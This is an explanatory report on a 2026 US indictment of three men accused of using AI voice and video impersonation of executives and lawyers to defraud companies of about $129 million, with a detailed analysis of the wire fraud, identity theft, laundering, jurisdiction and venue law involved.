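# The $129 million AI impersonation case: charges, European arrests and extradition

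## The defendants and the alleged fraud

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, over a fraud that allegedly took more than $129 million from companies in the United States and elsewhere. Prosecutors say the men and their associates used AI to imitate chief executives and lawyers, and persuaded employees to wire company money to accounts the group controlled. Police had already arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in Britain. The United States had requested their extradition, but the requests were still pending on the day of the announcement, and no jury has heard the case.

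### The announcement

Jamie McDonald, the United States Attorney for the Southern District of New York, and James C. Barnacle Jr., who runs the New York field office of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), announced the case. McDonald heads the prosecutors' office for the federal court district that includes Manhattan. Their press release, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), gives the dates of the arrests (17 June for Soall, 5 August for Hazan, 7 September for Sheetrit) and reports the unsealing of an indictment. Spain's National Police and Britain's National Crime Agency helped the FBI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *3 charged in $129 million scheme using AI to impersonate executives* (2026).

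An indictment is a formal accusation approved by a US grand jury. A federal grand jury consists of 16 to 23 citizens who hear the prosecutors' evidence in private. No judge is present, and the defence does not take part. The jurors can vote to indict if at least 12 of them find probable cause to believe that a person committed a crime, which is a much lower standard than conviction requires.

The indictment charges each of the three men with the same seven counts. Two cover the fraud itself (wire fraud and conspiring to commit it), two allege aggravated identity theft, and the other three cover the proceeds (two of money laundering and one of conspiring to launder). Each count is a separate charged offence that needs its own proof and verdict. This list of charges comes from Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a post on a small blog whose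 writer went through the press release in detail. It fits the maximum of 104 years in prison for each man reported in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026), since five counts at 20 years and two at two years add up to 104.

Unsealing means making public an indictment that the court had kept secret. Federal rules let a judge seal an indictment until the defendant is in custody, usually because a suspect who learns of the charge may flee. In this case the announcement came about two months after the last of the three arrests. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) and an Associated Press story that ABC News published as *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) both cite the indictment directly, but neither gives a filing date, docket number or judge's name. It is therefore unclear from these reports whether the indictment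 already existed when Spanish police arrested Soall in June or whether prosecutors obtained it afterwards.

The law presumes each of the three men innocent, and a jury may convict on a count only if the government proves it beyond a reasonable doubt. Some coverage has been careless on this point. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) presents the impersonation as fact in its headline and first sentence, and uses "allegedly" only after that.

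### The three men

Prosecutors describe Jacob Soall, 41, as "of Marbella, Spain, and the United Kingdom" and list two aliases for him, "Seba Clarke" and "Rocky Balboa". They allege that he mainly played the lawyers, and that he was usually the one speaking when a targeted employee talked to a supposed British attorney at a large firm. They say he worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

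Journalists disagree about Soall's nationality. Woollacott calls him a UK citizen, Greig calls him Spanish, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* describes him as a dual Spanish-British national. The prosecutors' description gives places of residence, which the reporters may have interpreted differently. Nationality can matter when one country asks another to extradite someone.

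Sharon Hazan, 54, of Israel, has four aliases in the press release: "Superman Cash", "Impossible Mission", "Fat Boy" and "Ron". Prosecutors mainly allege that he laundered the proceeds. They quote him boasting that he had laundered more than $400 million in three years, and they cite his 2008 conviction in Manhattan for conspiracy to commit bank fraud.

Prosecutors describe Guy Sheetrit, 42, as being of Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The press release lists no alias for him. He too allegedly laundered proceeds, but public accounts give much less detail about his role than about Soall's or Hazan's. The legal news service Law360 reports in *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* that one of the three faces extradition from London. The other two were arrested in Spain, so this must be Sheetrit.

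Soall allegedly played lawyers, and Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly handled money. The prosecutors attribute playing the chief executives, and running the software that imitated them, to the three men "and their co-conspirators" as a group. A co-conspirator is anyone who, on the prosecutors' theory, joined the criminal agreement, whether or not a grand jury has charged that person. The Jerusalem Post reports that further co-conspirators, whom the authorities have not identified, controlled receiving bank accounts abroad. The alleged group is therefore larger than the three defendants, though the prosecutors have not said how much larger, and the person who spoke in a chief executive's voice on any particular call may not be one of the three.

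### From the first message to the cryptocurrency

Prosecutors date the scheme to between 2024 and 2026. ABC News, citing the indictment, narrows that to July 2024 to February 2026. Li (2026), in *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*, splits the alleged method into two stages, a false executive followed by a false lawyer, which fairly summarizes what the victims would have experienced. The alleged scheme also involved work before and after those stages, and the order of events helps explain why experienced staff might have gone along.

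The group allegedly began by picking out employees who had the authority to move large sums, most often in the accounting department. McDonald said in a statement that the fraudsters deceived "corporate executives", but prosecutors otherwise describe the targets as lower-level employees. The trick depends on deceiving someone who can send money but would hesitate to question the boss.

The employee then received a message, purportedly from the company's chief executive, asking for help with a confidential financial transaction. According to the Associated Press, this was an email. Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, adds that the messages sometimes came through electronic signature services such as DocuSign, which would make a request look more like ordinary deal paperwork.

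In one example Edelson gives, an employee of a large New York investment firm read a message in October 2024, apparently from the firm's chief executive, that began, "We need to bring you into a deal we're working on." The message said the other companies in the deal required the employee to sign a nondisclosure agreement, a contract to keep information secret. The deal did not exist, but real mergers and acquisitions often start under such agreements, with only a few people informed, and an employee in finance would know that. Secrecy therefore gave an innocent explanation for why the chief executive was bypassing normal channels and why the employee was not to mention the deal to anyone, both of which should otherwise have looked odd.

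A phone or video call followed, in which the group allegedly used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and, in some cases, face. Because anyone can sign an email with someone else's name, companies commonly advise staff to check a suspicious one by speaking to the sender. An employee who had just heard the boss's voice confirm the request would feel that they had done so.

During this contact, the fake chief executive told the employee to get in touch with a lawyer at a large international law firm who was supposedly working on the same transaction. The lawyer was also fake. This gave a nervous employee something the imitated voice alone could not, a second opinion, apparently from an outside professional with no reason to lie. It also moved the conversation from the impersonated boss, whose habits and opinions the employee might know, to a stranger whose behavior the employee could not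 compare with anything.

It is harder to tell how much the lawyer's part relied on AI. Prosecutors say in their general description that the group used the technology to impersonate the voices or images of both executives and attorneys. Their step-by-step account, which McClallen (2026) reproduces at length in *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence*, mentions the technology for the chief executive's calls but says only that the conspirators "also" impersonated the lawyers. Greig reads this as AI in both places. But an employee who has never heard a given London solicitor speak does not need a good copy of that solicitor's voice, so a confident man with a script might be enough. The "Lawyer Call" document supports this possibility. Its alleged purposes were to help Soall sound like a practising attorney and to provide language for persuading employees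 not to discuss the matter with their colleagues.

The purported lawyer eventually told the employee to pay. Believing the payment was for the transaction, the employee wired a large sum to a bank account that members of the conspiracy allegedly controlled. NJTODAY.NEWS lists receiving accounts in nine countries: Austria, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

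At the New York firm, the employee had already authorised a transfer of $2.85 million when the operations department stopped it. The transfer failed because an ordinary internal control required it to pass a second department, which the false executive and the false lawyer had not let into the secret. Edelson does not report why the department stepped in. He describes no imitated voice in this episode, only the message and the referral to a lawyer. This attempt is the only one in the public accounts that someone is known to have blocked.

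When a payment went through, the group allegedly converted the money into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors say this was meant to hide where the money came from and who owned and controlled it. The proceeds then went to the three defendants and others in the scheme, according to court documents cited by the Associated Press. Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly worked mostly on this last stage.

### Who lost money, and how much

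The prosecutors list six losses and identify the companies only by their line of business and where they are headquartered.

| Company, as the prosecutors describe it | Headquarters | Alleged loss | Share of $129 million |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Financial technology company | United Kingdom | $11,578,474 | 9.0% |
| Pet food company | Florida | $5,242,747 | 4.1% |
| Hospital system | Missouri | $4,829,580 | 3.7% |
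| Mutual fund company | Massachusetts | $4,639,918 | 3.6% |
| Hospital system | California | $2,968,497 | 2.3% |
| Bank | Rhode Island | $2,684,580 | 2.1% |
| **Six companies together** | | **$31,943,796** | **24.8%** |

That is about a quarter of the alleged total. The other $97 million or so has no public breakdown. ABC News lists the six "among other victims", so the gap doesn't contradict the total, but prosecutors have so far asserted most of it without public supporting detail. The indictment or evidence at a trial may provide that detail.

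The six companies have little in common except staff who can send several million dollars at once. The pet food maker and the hospital system, for example, have different trades, regulators and types of customer. The bank and the mutual fund company move other people's money and presumably have stricter payment controls than most. None of the six has its headquarters in New York.

The press release gives the total as "more than $100 million" in its opening and more than $129 million later on, while McDonald put it at approximately $129 million. Journalists have rounded it up to $130 million or down to $120 million. These are all compatible with a single figure slightly above $129 million, and there is no sign that the prosecutors have revised their estimate.

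According to the Associated Press, the indictment accuses the three men of targeting thousands of companies across the world. That figure refers to companies the group allegedly tried to defraud, not to those that paid. Even 2,000 companies over the twenty months from July 2024 to February 2026 would be about a hundred a month, or more than three a day. It is hard to imagine a small group holding live video calls at that rate while imitating a different executive each time, so "targeted" probably covers many companies where an employee ignored an email.

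The number of companies that lost money is unknown, but the itemised losses allow a rough estimate. They average about $5.3 million, so if the remaining $97 million came in losses of that size, there would be about 18 more victims, for a total of about 24. Prosecutors tend to cite their most striking examples, so the true average may well be lower and the number of victims higher. Either way, the figures suggest that nearly every attempt failed and that a few dozen successes, perhaps more, produced all of the money. The count could also grow, as Greig reports that the FBI has urged other companies that may have been victims to come forward.

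### The term "super intelligence"

Nearly every news report describes the technology in this case as artificial intelligence, but the prosecutors call it "super intelligence", or "SI", in their press release. Bot Mutiny notes that the phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the release. McDonald speaks of "SI technology" and warns of "SI-enabled crime".

Several newsrooms have replaced the prosecutors' term "SI technology." ABC News omits it from its quotation of McDonald and introduces the quotation with "AI technology" instead, and Greig does something similar. McClallen keeps the prosecutors' wording but writes it as one word, "superintelligence," in his headline, which could badly mislead readers. In AI research, that word usually means a system that far surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task. Nothing in the public allegations requires such a system. The prosecutors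 describe software that imitated particular people's voices and faces on calls. Most people know these imitations as deepfakes, the word Woollacott uses. This kind of software learns from recordings of a person and then generates new speech or video in that person's likeness. It was on the market years before the events in this case, and it doesn't need superhuman intelligence to fool an accountant.

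### What is still unknown, and the defence's response

Prosecutors have not named the tools that the group allegedly used, and according to Bot Mutiny, the press release does not explain how the imitation worked. It could have been a live conversion of one person's speech into another's during the call, or audio and video prepared beforehand. Live conversion would let the impostor answer an employee's questions in the chief executive's voice, whereas prepared recordings would work only for a short call that kept to a plan. The source of the recordings that the group would have needed to create the imitation is also not public, although chief executives of sizeable companies tend to have plenty online, from interviews and investor calls.

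It is not publicly known whether any of the money has been recovered. The $129 million is the amount the companies allegedly sent. The amount still missing may be smaller, because banks can sometimes freeze or reverse a transfer if the victim notices quickly, and police can sometimes seize cryptocurrency. Prosecutors have not said how much each defendant allegedly received.

The defence has said nothing in public so far. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond when the Associated Press emailed them on the day of the announcement, and the agency could not establish whether Hazan had a lawyer. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* carried the same report the next morning, with no answer from either lawyer. Bot Mutiny found no defence response in the press release or in two other news reports on 7 November, and the NJTODAY.NEWS article of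 11 November contains none. A few days of silence is not surprising from lawyers whose clients are contesting or considering extradition in two foreign countries, and it is not evidence of guilt. But every published detail of the scheme therefore comes from the prosecution.

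## Conspiracy and wire fraud: what must be proved

The seven counts that Bot Mutiny lists fall into five kinds of charge.

| Charge | Counts | What it punishes |
|---|---:|---|
| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | 1 | Agreeing with others to carry out the fraud |
| Wire fraud | 1 | Carrying it out by phone, internet or bank wire |
| Aggravated identity theft | 2 | Using real people's identities to commit it |
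| Conspiracy to launder money | 1 | Agreeing with others to launder the proceeds |
| Money laundering | 2 | Laundering them |

If the three men stood trial together, jurors would have to reach 21 separate verdicts. They might convict Soall of wire fraud and acquit Sheetrit of it, or convict Hazan of laundering and acquit him of the fraud. The case depends on the two fraud counts because the other five all presuppose an underlying crime.

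### The elements of wire fraud

Federal wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) has three elements, or facts that prosecutors must prove to convict: a scheme to defraud, money or property as its object, and the use of interstate or foreign wires to further it. Prosecutors must also show that the lies were material and that the defendant acted knowingly, with intent to defraud.

A scheme to defraud is a plan to obtain something of value by deception. The alleged plan here was an invented deal, vouched for by a false chief executive and a false lawyer. If prosecutors prove those facts, a defendant would probably struggle to argue that there was no scheme. Materiality is also unlikely to be hard to prove. A lie is material if it could influence the decision of the person who hears it, and an accountant deciding whether to make a payment cares a great deal about who ordered it. The Supreme Court held in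 *Neder v. United States* (1999) that prosecutors must prove materiality but need not prove that the victim relied on the lie or lost money, so a defendant gains little by saying that the employees should have known better.

Prosecutors must prove intent for each defendant individually. If Soall used the "Lawyer Call" script to pose as a British attorney, jurors could easily infer that he meant to deceive, but prosecutors would still have to connect the script to him and to actual calls. The individual roles that prosecutors describe for Hazan and Sheetrit are mostly laundering. ABC News and Greig both say all three men deceived employees, but neither attributes a particular call or message to Hazan or Sheetrit, so their intent will probably be the main dispute on these two counts.

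The money element looks simple, since the alleged object was cash. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), obtaining money through a material lie is enough, even if the defendant gives something of equal value in return and never meant to cause an economic loss. In that case, a contractor won painting work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. It did the painting and argued that the state had received what it paid for, but the Court upheld the convictions.

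Prosecutors hardly need *Kousisis* in this case. The companies allegedly received nothing for their millions, which would satisfy even the stricter rule the contractor wanted. The investment firm in New York stopped the payment in time and lost nothing, but the impostors allegedly intended a loss there too, and wire fraud does not require the scheme to succeed.

The remaining element is a wire transmission. Phone calls, video calls, emails, electronic signature requests and bank transfers all qualify if they cross a state line or the US border. The statute also covers anyone who "causes" a transmission, so a defendant does not have to send the message himself. The person who tricked a hospital employee in Missouri into instructing a bank to pay a foreign account caused that transmission, even though the employee sent it.

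Prosecutors can charge each such transmission as a separate count. They filed a single wire fraud count, although the scheme allegedly targeted thousands of companies. Press accounts do not make clear whether that count covers the whole scheme or rests on particular transmissions.

### Why the use of AI is not an element

None of these elements requires the use of artificial intelligence. The wire fraud statute, which Congress passed in 1952, covers "writings, signs, signals, pictures, or sounds" sent by wire. That includes imitated voices and faces, however they are produced. The same two fraud counts would apply if a mimic had telephoned the same employees and imitated their chief executives without AI.

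The wire fraud statute is deliberately broad, and prosecutors like that. The law professor O'Sullivan (2024) quotes their mantra, "when in doubt, charge wire fraud", and lists computer scams, bribery and smuggling among the things it has covered. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Decision Clarifies Scope of Honest Services Wire Fraud Statute* reports that defendants in a bribery case argued that Congress's narrower bribery laws should limit the wire fraud statute. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind trial judges in Manhattan, disagreed and repeated its view that the statute "reaches any scheme to defraud involving money or property".

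So prosecutors do not have to name the software, explain how it worked or, for these counts, prove that anyone used it. The Supreme Court upheld a mail fraud conviction in *United States v. Miller* (1985) even though the trial evidence supported only part of the scheme described in the indictment. By the same reasoning, jurors who doubted the evidence of voice cloning could still convict a man if they believed he had posed as a London solicitor to get a company's money.

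The technology could still help show who did what. If investigators found imitation software on a defendant's laptop alongside recordings of a victim's chief executive, that would tie him to the calls. No such discovery has been made public. Edelson reports that Sheetrit founded a digital marketing company, Over The Top SEO, and that its website mentions his interests in AI and cybersecurity. Those interests do not come close to showing that he cloned anyone's voice, and the public allegations do not link them to voice cloning.

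### How conspiracy covers someone who never spoke to a victim

The conspiracy count, under section 1349, punishes the agreement itself. Prosecutors must prove that two or more people agreed to commit wire fraud and that the defendant knowingly and intentionally joined the agreement. The Second Circuit held in *United States v. Roy* (2015) that section 1349, unlike the general federal conspiracy law, does not require proof of an overt act, meaning a step taken to carry out the plan. The alleged calls and transfers in this case would nevertheless supply many such acts.

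Criminal agreements are rarely written down, so jurors may infer one from how people behaved. Calls that follow a pattern, a lawyer who is ready when the chief executive mentions him, and a bank account already set up to receive the money would all suggest coordination. A man who agrees that others will lie while he helps in another way is as guilty of conspiracy as the liars, even if he has not met all of them.

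A defendant must know what kind of plan he is joining, which for this count means knowing that the group intended to get money by deceiving people. He does not have to know which companies it would target, that the deception involved chief executives, or that anyone would use AI. A general suspicion that his associates were criminals would not be enough, nor would being friends with them or being present when they discussed business.

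A defendant who sent no message can also be convicted on the separate wire fraud count. Under the law of aiding and abetting, someone who intentionally helps another person commit a crime is guilty of that crime. Under a rule from *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a member of a conspiracy is also responsible for crimes that other members commit to further it, if he could reasonably have foreseen them. This rule does not cover crimes completed before he joined, so a man who joined in 2025 would not be guilty, merely by joining, of a wire fraud that his partners had completed in 2024.

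### What a defendant accused only of moving money could argue

The best argument for a man in this position is probably timing. That fraud had succeeded once the company's money reached an account the group controlled. Someone who first became involved after that, to convert the money into cryptocurrency, might be guilty of laundering, but he would not have agreed to defraud anybody.

The prosecution has two answers, and both depend on facts that are not yet public. First, a false lawyer needs an account number before telling an employee where to send $5 million, so whoever arranged the receiving accounts contributed before the deception was complete. Second, the group allegedly went from company to company for about twenty months, and a man who laundered the proceeds of one fraud knowing that another would follow was helping to make the next one worthwhile. The case would be much weaker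 against someone who made only a single conversion into cryptocurrency at the very end.

He could also deny knowing where the money came from. Laundering clients may be drug dealers, tax evaders or people hiding assets from a spouse, and a launderer may prefer not to ask. Prosecutors can invoke conscious avoidance, a rule that treats a person as knowing something if he realises it is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. In a conspiracy case, the rule can establish that a defendant knew the plan's unlawful aim, but prosecutors must still prove that he intended to take part.

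If Hazan made the boasts attributed to him, they are damaging on the laundering counts but much less so on the fraud counts. He allegedly said that he had been laundering money since 1994 and was "number one all over the world" among professional launderers. Jurors might find it hard to believe that such an expert had no idea what he was handling. But even if all $129 million from this scheme passed through his hands, about two thirds of the $400 million he allegedly boasted of came from elsewhere. His lawyers could say that this describes a contractor who had many customers and knew little about any one of them.

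Each side can cite an old Supreme Court case about suppliers. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court upheld an appeals court's reversal of the conspiracy convictions of people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers, because supplying a criminal does not by itself mean joining his conspiracy. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had for years sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. The quantity and the long cooperation showed a shared purpose. For Hazan and Sheetrit, comparable evidence would include repeated dealings with the callers, advance notice of incoming payments, or a share of the takings instead of an ordinary fee.

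The Jerusalem Post also reports that both men were allegedly involved in more than laundering, but does not say how. If their involvement included calling employees or opening accounts, the defence that they only moved money would be much weaker.

### When US law covers a fraud run from abroad

None of the three men appears to have lived in the United States during the alleged scheme. Foreigners can be prosecuted for crimes committed there, but American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. The Second Circuit has decided that Congress did not do so for wire fraud, so prosecutors must show that the alleged fraud was domestic, even though the callers may have been in Spain.

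The test comes from the Second Circuit's *Bascuñán v. Elsaca* (2019), a civil suit in which a wealthy Chilean accused his former financial manager of stealing from him. A case is domestic if the defendant used American wires to further the scheme and that use was a core component of it. According to Midpage's summary of *Bascuñán v. Elsaca*, the money was in American accounts, and ordering transfers out of New York over American wires was a core component of the schemes. The court considered each alleged scheme separately and found all of them domestic except one involving sham management fees.

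A year later, in *United States v. Napout* (2020), the court applied the same test to two South American football officials convicted of taking bribes. They argued that the wire fraud law focused on their disloyalty to their football organisations, which had happened abroad. The judges rejected this because section 1343 focuses on the use of wires to further the fraud, according to Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Upholds FIFA Convictions, Denying Extraterritoriality and Vagueness Challenges*. The American wires had been integral to paying the bribes. Midpage's *United States v. Napout* summarises the requirement as wire use that is essential and not merely incidental.

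The conspiracy count covers conduct abroad only as far as the fraud count does. A&O Shearman's *Second Circuit Upholds Jury Conviction Of Two Officials In FIFA* quotes the general rule that a conspiracy charge has the same territorial reach as the crime the conspirators planned.

The Missouri hospital system should be an easy case even though the caller was in Marbella, assuming that the employee and the bank account were in the United States. The call from the false chief executive would have entered the country by wire, and the $4.8 million would have left an American account by wire. The fraud depended on both, because the call deceived the employee and the transfer delivered the money.

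The British financial technology company is harder, and its $11.6 million is the largest of the itemised losses. Suppose that someone in Spain called an employee in London, who then paid from a British bank into a Portuguese account. On those facts the fraud used no American wires, and section 1343 would not cover it. Several facts could change the answer:

- The money may have gone to an account in the United States, one of the nine countries where the group allegedly received funds. An American destination chosen by the group would be strong evidence of a core component.
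- The payment may have been in dollars. Banks outside the United States often settle dollar payments through American banks, and prosecutors could say that the transfer depended on this. The defence could reply that the currency was incidental and that euros would have done just as well. The loss is public only as a dollar figure, which may be a conversion from pounds.
- The employee may have worked in an American office. The prosecutors have disclosed only where the company has its headquarters.

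An email that happened to pass through an American server would be a much weaker link. A&O Shearman notes that US authorities have at times relied on links that slight in foreign bribery cases, but under *Bascuñán* such a link looks incidental.

Prosecutors may also argue that the British loss was part of a single worldwide scheme with the American wires at its core. The defence could point out that the judges in *Bascuñán* examined each scheme separately. But the Chilean case involved several different ways of taking money, whereas this one allegedly involved the same trick repeated on different companies. The argument may affect the size of the case more than its outcome, since one clearly domestic fraud would be enough to convict. A foreign loss can still count at sentencing. In an order about OneCoin, a fraudulent cryptocurrency sold around the world, the Second Circuit (2025) confirmed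 that neither the wire fraud statute nor the conspiracy statute applies abroad, yet treated the foreign part of the fraud as "relevant conduct".

Appeals courts differ on this test. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Paper on Extraterritorial Application of the Wire Fraud Statute* (2025) reports that the First Circuit, and apparently the Ninth, agree with the Second, while the Fourth Circuit seems to accept any use of American wires. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Fourth Circuit case in 2023. Prosecutors therefore face a stricter test in Manhattan, where they charged these men, than they would have in Maryland or Virginia.

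### Why the case is in Manhattan

Prosecutors must also show, for each count, that the venue is proper, meaning that the trial may lawfully take place in that district. The Constitution requires trial in the state and district where the defendant committed the crime. Prosecutors need only show that venue is more likely than not proper, a lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

None of the six itemised companies has its headquarters in New York, and no published account explains why prosecutors could legally bring the case there. The possible grounds below are therefore inferences from the alleged facts.

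The October 2024 attempt on the New York investment firm is the most obvious basis for venue in the Southern District. The firm lost nothing, but that does not affect venue. A wire fraud can be tried where a wire that furthered the scheme began, travelled or ended, and a conspiracy can be tried wherever any member did something to advance it. The $2.85 million may never have left the firm's bank, so venue based on this attempt would have to rest on the messages and any calls that reached the employee. The employee's location also matters, because the Southern District covers Manhattan, the Bronx and six counties to the north, but not Brooklyn or Queens, and Edelson's report gives the firm's location only as New York.

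For Hazan and Sheetrit, the Second Circuit also requires that the defendant knew, or could have foreseen, that something furthering the crime would happen in the district. Prosecutors would presumably argue that anyone helping to defraud companies with large sums to send could expect some of those companies to be in Manhattan.

Bank transfers are another possible ground. A dollar payment from Missouri to Portugal may well pass through a correspondent bank in Manhattan, which handles payments between banks that have no direct account with each other. Prosecutors would need records showing that particular payments took that route.

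The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Abouammo v. United States* is a reason to examine these grounds closely. The defendant, a former Twitter employee, created a fake invoice at his home in Seattle and emailed it to a San Francisco FBI agent. Prosecutors tried him in San Francisco for falsifying a document to obstruct an investigation. The justices unanimously held that this was the wrong venue. Venue depends on where the defendant did what the statute prohibits, and this statute prohibits only the falsification, which he completed in Seattle before he sent the email.

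Wire fraud is different because sending the communication is part of the crime. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Confines §1519 Venue for Document Falsification Charges* (2026) describes the ruling as applying to laws that prohibit a single discrete act. Coleman's *Federal criminal venue after Abouammo* (2026) notes that prosecutors can still bring a case where conduct continues across districts, as when a man in Maryland threatens a witness in Missouri by telephone. A fraudulent call from Spain to Manhattan looks much more like that threat than like a document forged in a Seattle house.

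The defence could still contest venue. The *Abouammo* opinion relied on a 1944 case in which the Court held that a person who illegally posted dentures from Illinois to Delaware could be tried only in Illinois, because the sender's crime was complete once the dentures were in the post. A defendant might argue that a caller in Spain likewise completes his crime there. Congress has since provided that offences involving the mails or interstate transport may be tried in any district the goods or letters pass through, but Coleman notes that the justices left open whether Congress can extend venue beyond the place of the criminal conduct. Venue based on a payment that merely passed through a Manhattan bank is therefore easier to challenge than venue based on a call that someone in Manhattan answered.

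Venue for the other counts depends partly on where the fraud can be tried. The Second Circuit allows prosecutors to try aggravated identity theft wherever they could try the crime it accompanied. But in *United States v. Cabrales* (1998), as Coleman recounts, the Supreme Court refused to let Missouri prosecutors try a woman for laundering money in Florida merely because the drug money came from Missouri. Congress later relaxed the rule for defendants who help move the proceeds out of the district where the original crime took place. It also lets prosecutors bring a laundering conspiracy charge wherever a member acted to further the conspiracy. If no money left Manhattan or passed through it, venue there could be hardest to establish for the two laundering counts.

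As a fallback, prosecutors may try crimes committed outside every US district in the district where a defendant first arrives under arrest. That rule would be awkward to use here, since the same prosecutors have to argue that the wire fraud was domestic. A successful challenge to venue might only delay the case. The Supreme Court ruled in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that when a conviction is overturned because the trial was held in the wrong place, the government may try the defendant again in the right one.

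## Identity theft and money laundering: what must be proved

The remaining five counts depend on the fraud, but each requires further proof. On the two identity theft counts, jurors must find that a defendant used a real person's identity to commit the fraud, or is legally responsible for someone who did. The three laundering counts concern what happened to the money, or what the men agreed should happen to it.

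*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, a blog post by Brinsa that quotes the indictment, gives the fullest public account of the impersonations. It lists the case number as S3 26 Cr. 168. The "S3" marks a third superseding indictment, which replaces earlier versions in the same case, so prosecutors had already brought charges under this number. The published accounts do not report when or against whom.

### The elements of aggravated identity theft

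A person commits aggravated identity theft (18 U.S.C. 1028A) by knowingly transferring, possessing or using another person's means of identification, without lawful authority, during and in relation to another felony listed in the statute. The list includes wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it, but not money laundering. If jurors decided that Hazan had laundered the money but had no part in the fraud, they should therefore acquit him of identity theft too.

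Lack of lawful authority should be easy to prove, since a chief executive is unlikely to have let strangers use his or her name to steal from the company. Defendants still have good reason to fight the charge because each count adds a mandatory two years to any other sentence, as the Department of Justice noted when it accused two men in Maryland of stealing digital currency.

### Whether a cloned voice identifies a person

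In 1998, Congress defined "means of identification" in section 1028(d)(7) as any name or number that can identify a specific individual, alone or together with other information. The statute's examples include Social Security numbers, passport numbers and "unique biometric data, such as fingerprint, voice print, retina or iris image".

A name can therefore be enough if it identifies one person. In *United States v. Mitchell* (2008), the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states overturned a conviction because the name on a false driving licence, Marcus Jackson, could have belonged to more than one man, and the other details on the licence did not settle which. That ruling is unlikely to help any defendant here. A chief executive's name and company together identify exactly one person, and a lawyer's name and law firm nearly always do too. The firm's name alone would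 not count, because the statute protects individuals.

The attempt on the New York investment firm shows how little prosecutors may need to prove. According to Brinsa, the opening email was sent on 8 October 2024, purported to come from the chief executive, and named an outside lawyer for the employee to call. If both were real people, the email used two means of identification before anyone imitated a voice.

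A cloned voice is a harder case. A voice print is a set of measurements of someone's speech, which some banks use to recognise customers on the telephone. The defence could argue that a cloned voice is a sound, not a set of measurements, and that the definition begins with the words "name or number". It could also argue that synthetic speech is only a good likeness of the chief executive's "unique" data, not the data itself.

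Voice-cloning software commonly turns recordings of a person into a numerical profile and generates speech from it, and voice-recognition systems use similar profiles. Because the statute also punishes possession, prosecutors could reasonably reply that a profile of a chief executive's voice stored on a defendant's computer might count as a voice print, even if the sound of the call did not. The list of biometric data also ends with "other unique physical representation", which could cover a realistic copy of a voice or face. Judges have also not read "name" narrowly. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in *United States v. Blixt* (2008) that forging a signature uses the victim's name, and a familiar voice on the telephone identifies a person much as a signature does.

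The leading cases on this statute concern names, numbers and signatures, so a ruling on synthetic speech would be new. Prosecutors have little reason to seek one, because the alleged method began with a message in the chief executive's name. Such a ruling would matter if a caller never gave a name and relied entirely on the employee to recognise the boss's voice.

### Knowing that the person was real

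In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court unanimously held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the identification belonged to another person. Ignacio Flores-Figueroa, a Mexican citizen working at a steel plant in Illinois, had given his employer counterfeit identity cards with numbers that turned out to be other people's. Someone who buys a card with an invented number may not know whether it belongs to anybody.

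Prosecutors can very easily prove that someone impersonating a chief executive knew the person was real. The employee obeys because the order seems to come from their actual boss, so an impostor who phones a company in its chief executive's name can hardly claim he thought he had invented the person. The "Lawyer Call" script may also help prosecutors. One line that Brinsa quotes begins, "XYZ said you'd probably ask if anyone else had been NDA'd", where "XYZ" stands for the chief executive. Whoever read it aloud presumably had to insert the right name for each company.

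The defence can more easily dispute that Soall knew the lawyer was a real person, because a swindler can invent a solicitor. Soall could say that he chose a plausible English name, or that an associate gave him one and he assumed it was fictitious. But according to Brinsa, the indictment alleges that the callers generally posed as real lawyers, many of them at firms among the world's 50 largest. In a statement quoted by McClallen, McDonald also accused the men of using the technology to "impersonate real people". The obvious reason to use a real lawyer's name is that an employee who looked it up would find a genuine profile on a genuine website. A saved copy of that profile on a defendant's computer, or a record of a search for it, would be strong evidence that he knew the lawyer was real.

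The word "generally" leaves open the possibility that some of the lawyers were invented. An identity theft count based on an invented lawyer would fail, however convincing the caller was, because the caller would not have taken a real person's identity.

### Whether the identity was at the crux of the crime

The defence's best legal argument comes from *Dubin v. United States* (2023). David Dubin helped run a psychology practice in Texas that overcharged Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, by overstating the qualifications of the employee who tested a patient. The bill included the patient's name and Medicaid number, so prosecutors added a charge of aggravated identity theft. Under their theory, almost anyone who padded a bill that included a customer's name would have committed identity theft.

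The Supreme Court rejected this. The use of the identity must be at the crux of what makes the conduct criminal, which in a fraud case means the identity itself must be part of the deception. The justices suggested asking whether the lie was about "who" was involved. Dubin lied about how his practice provided a service, but his bill named the right patient. The Court also warned that it is not enough that a name made the fraud easier, or even that the fraud would have been impossible without it.

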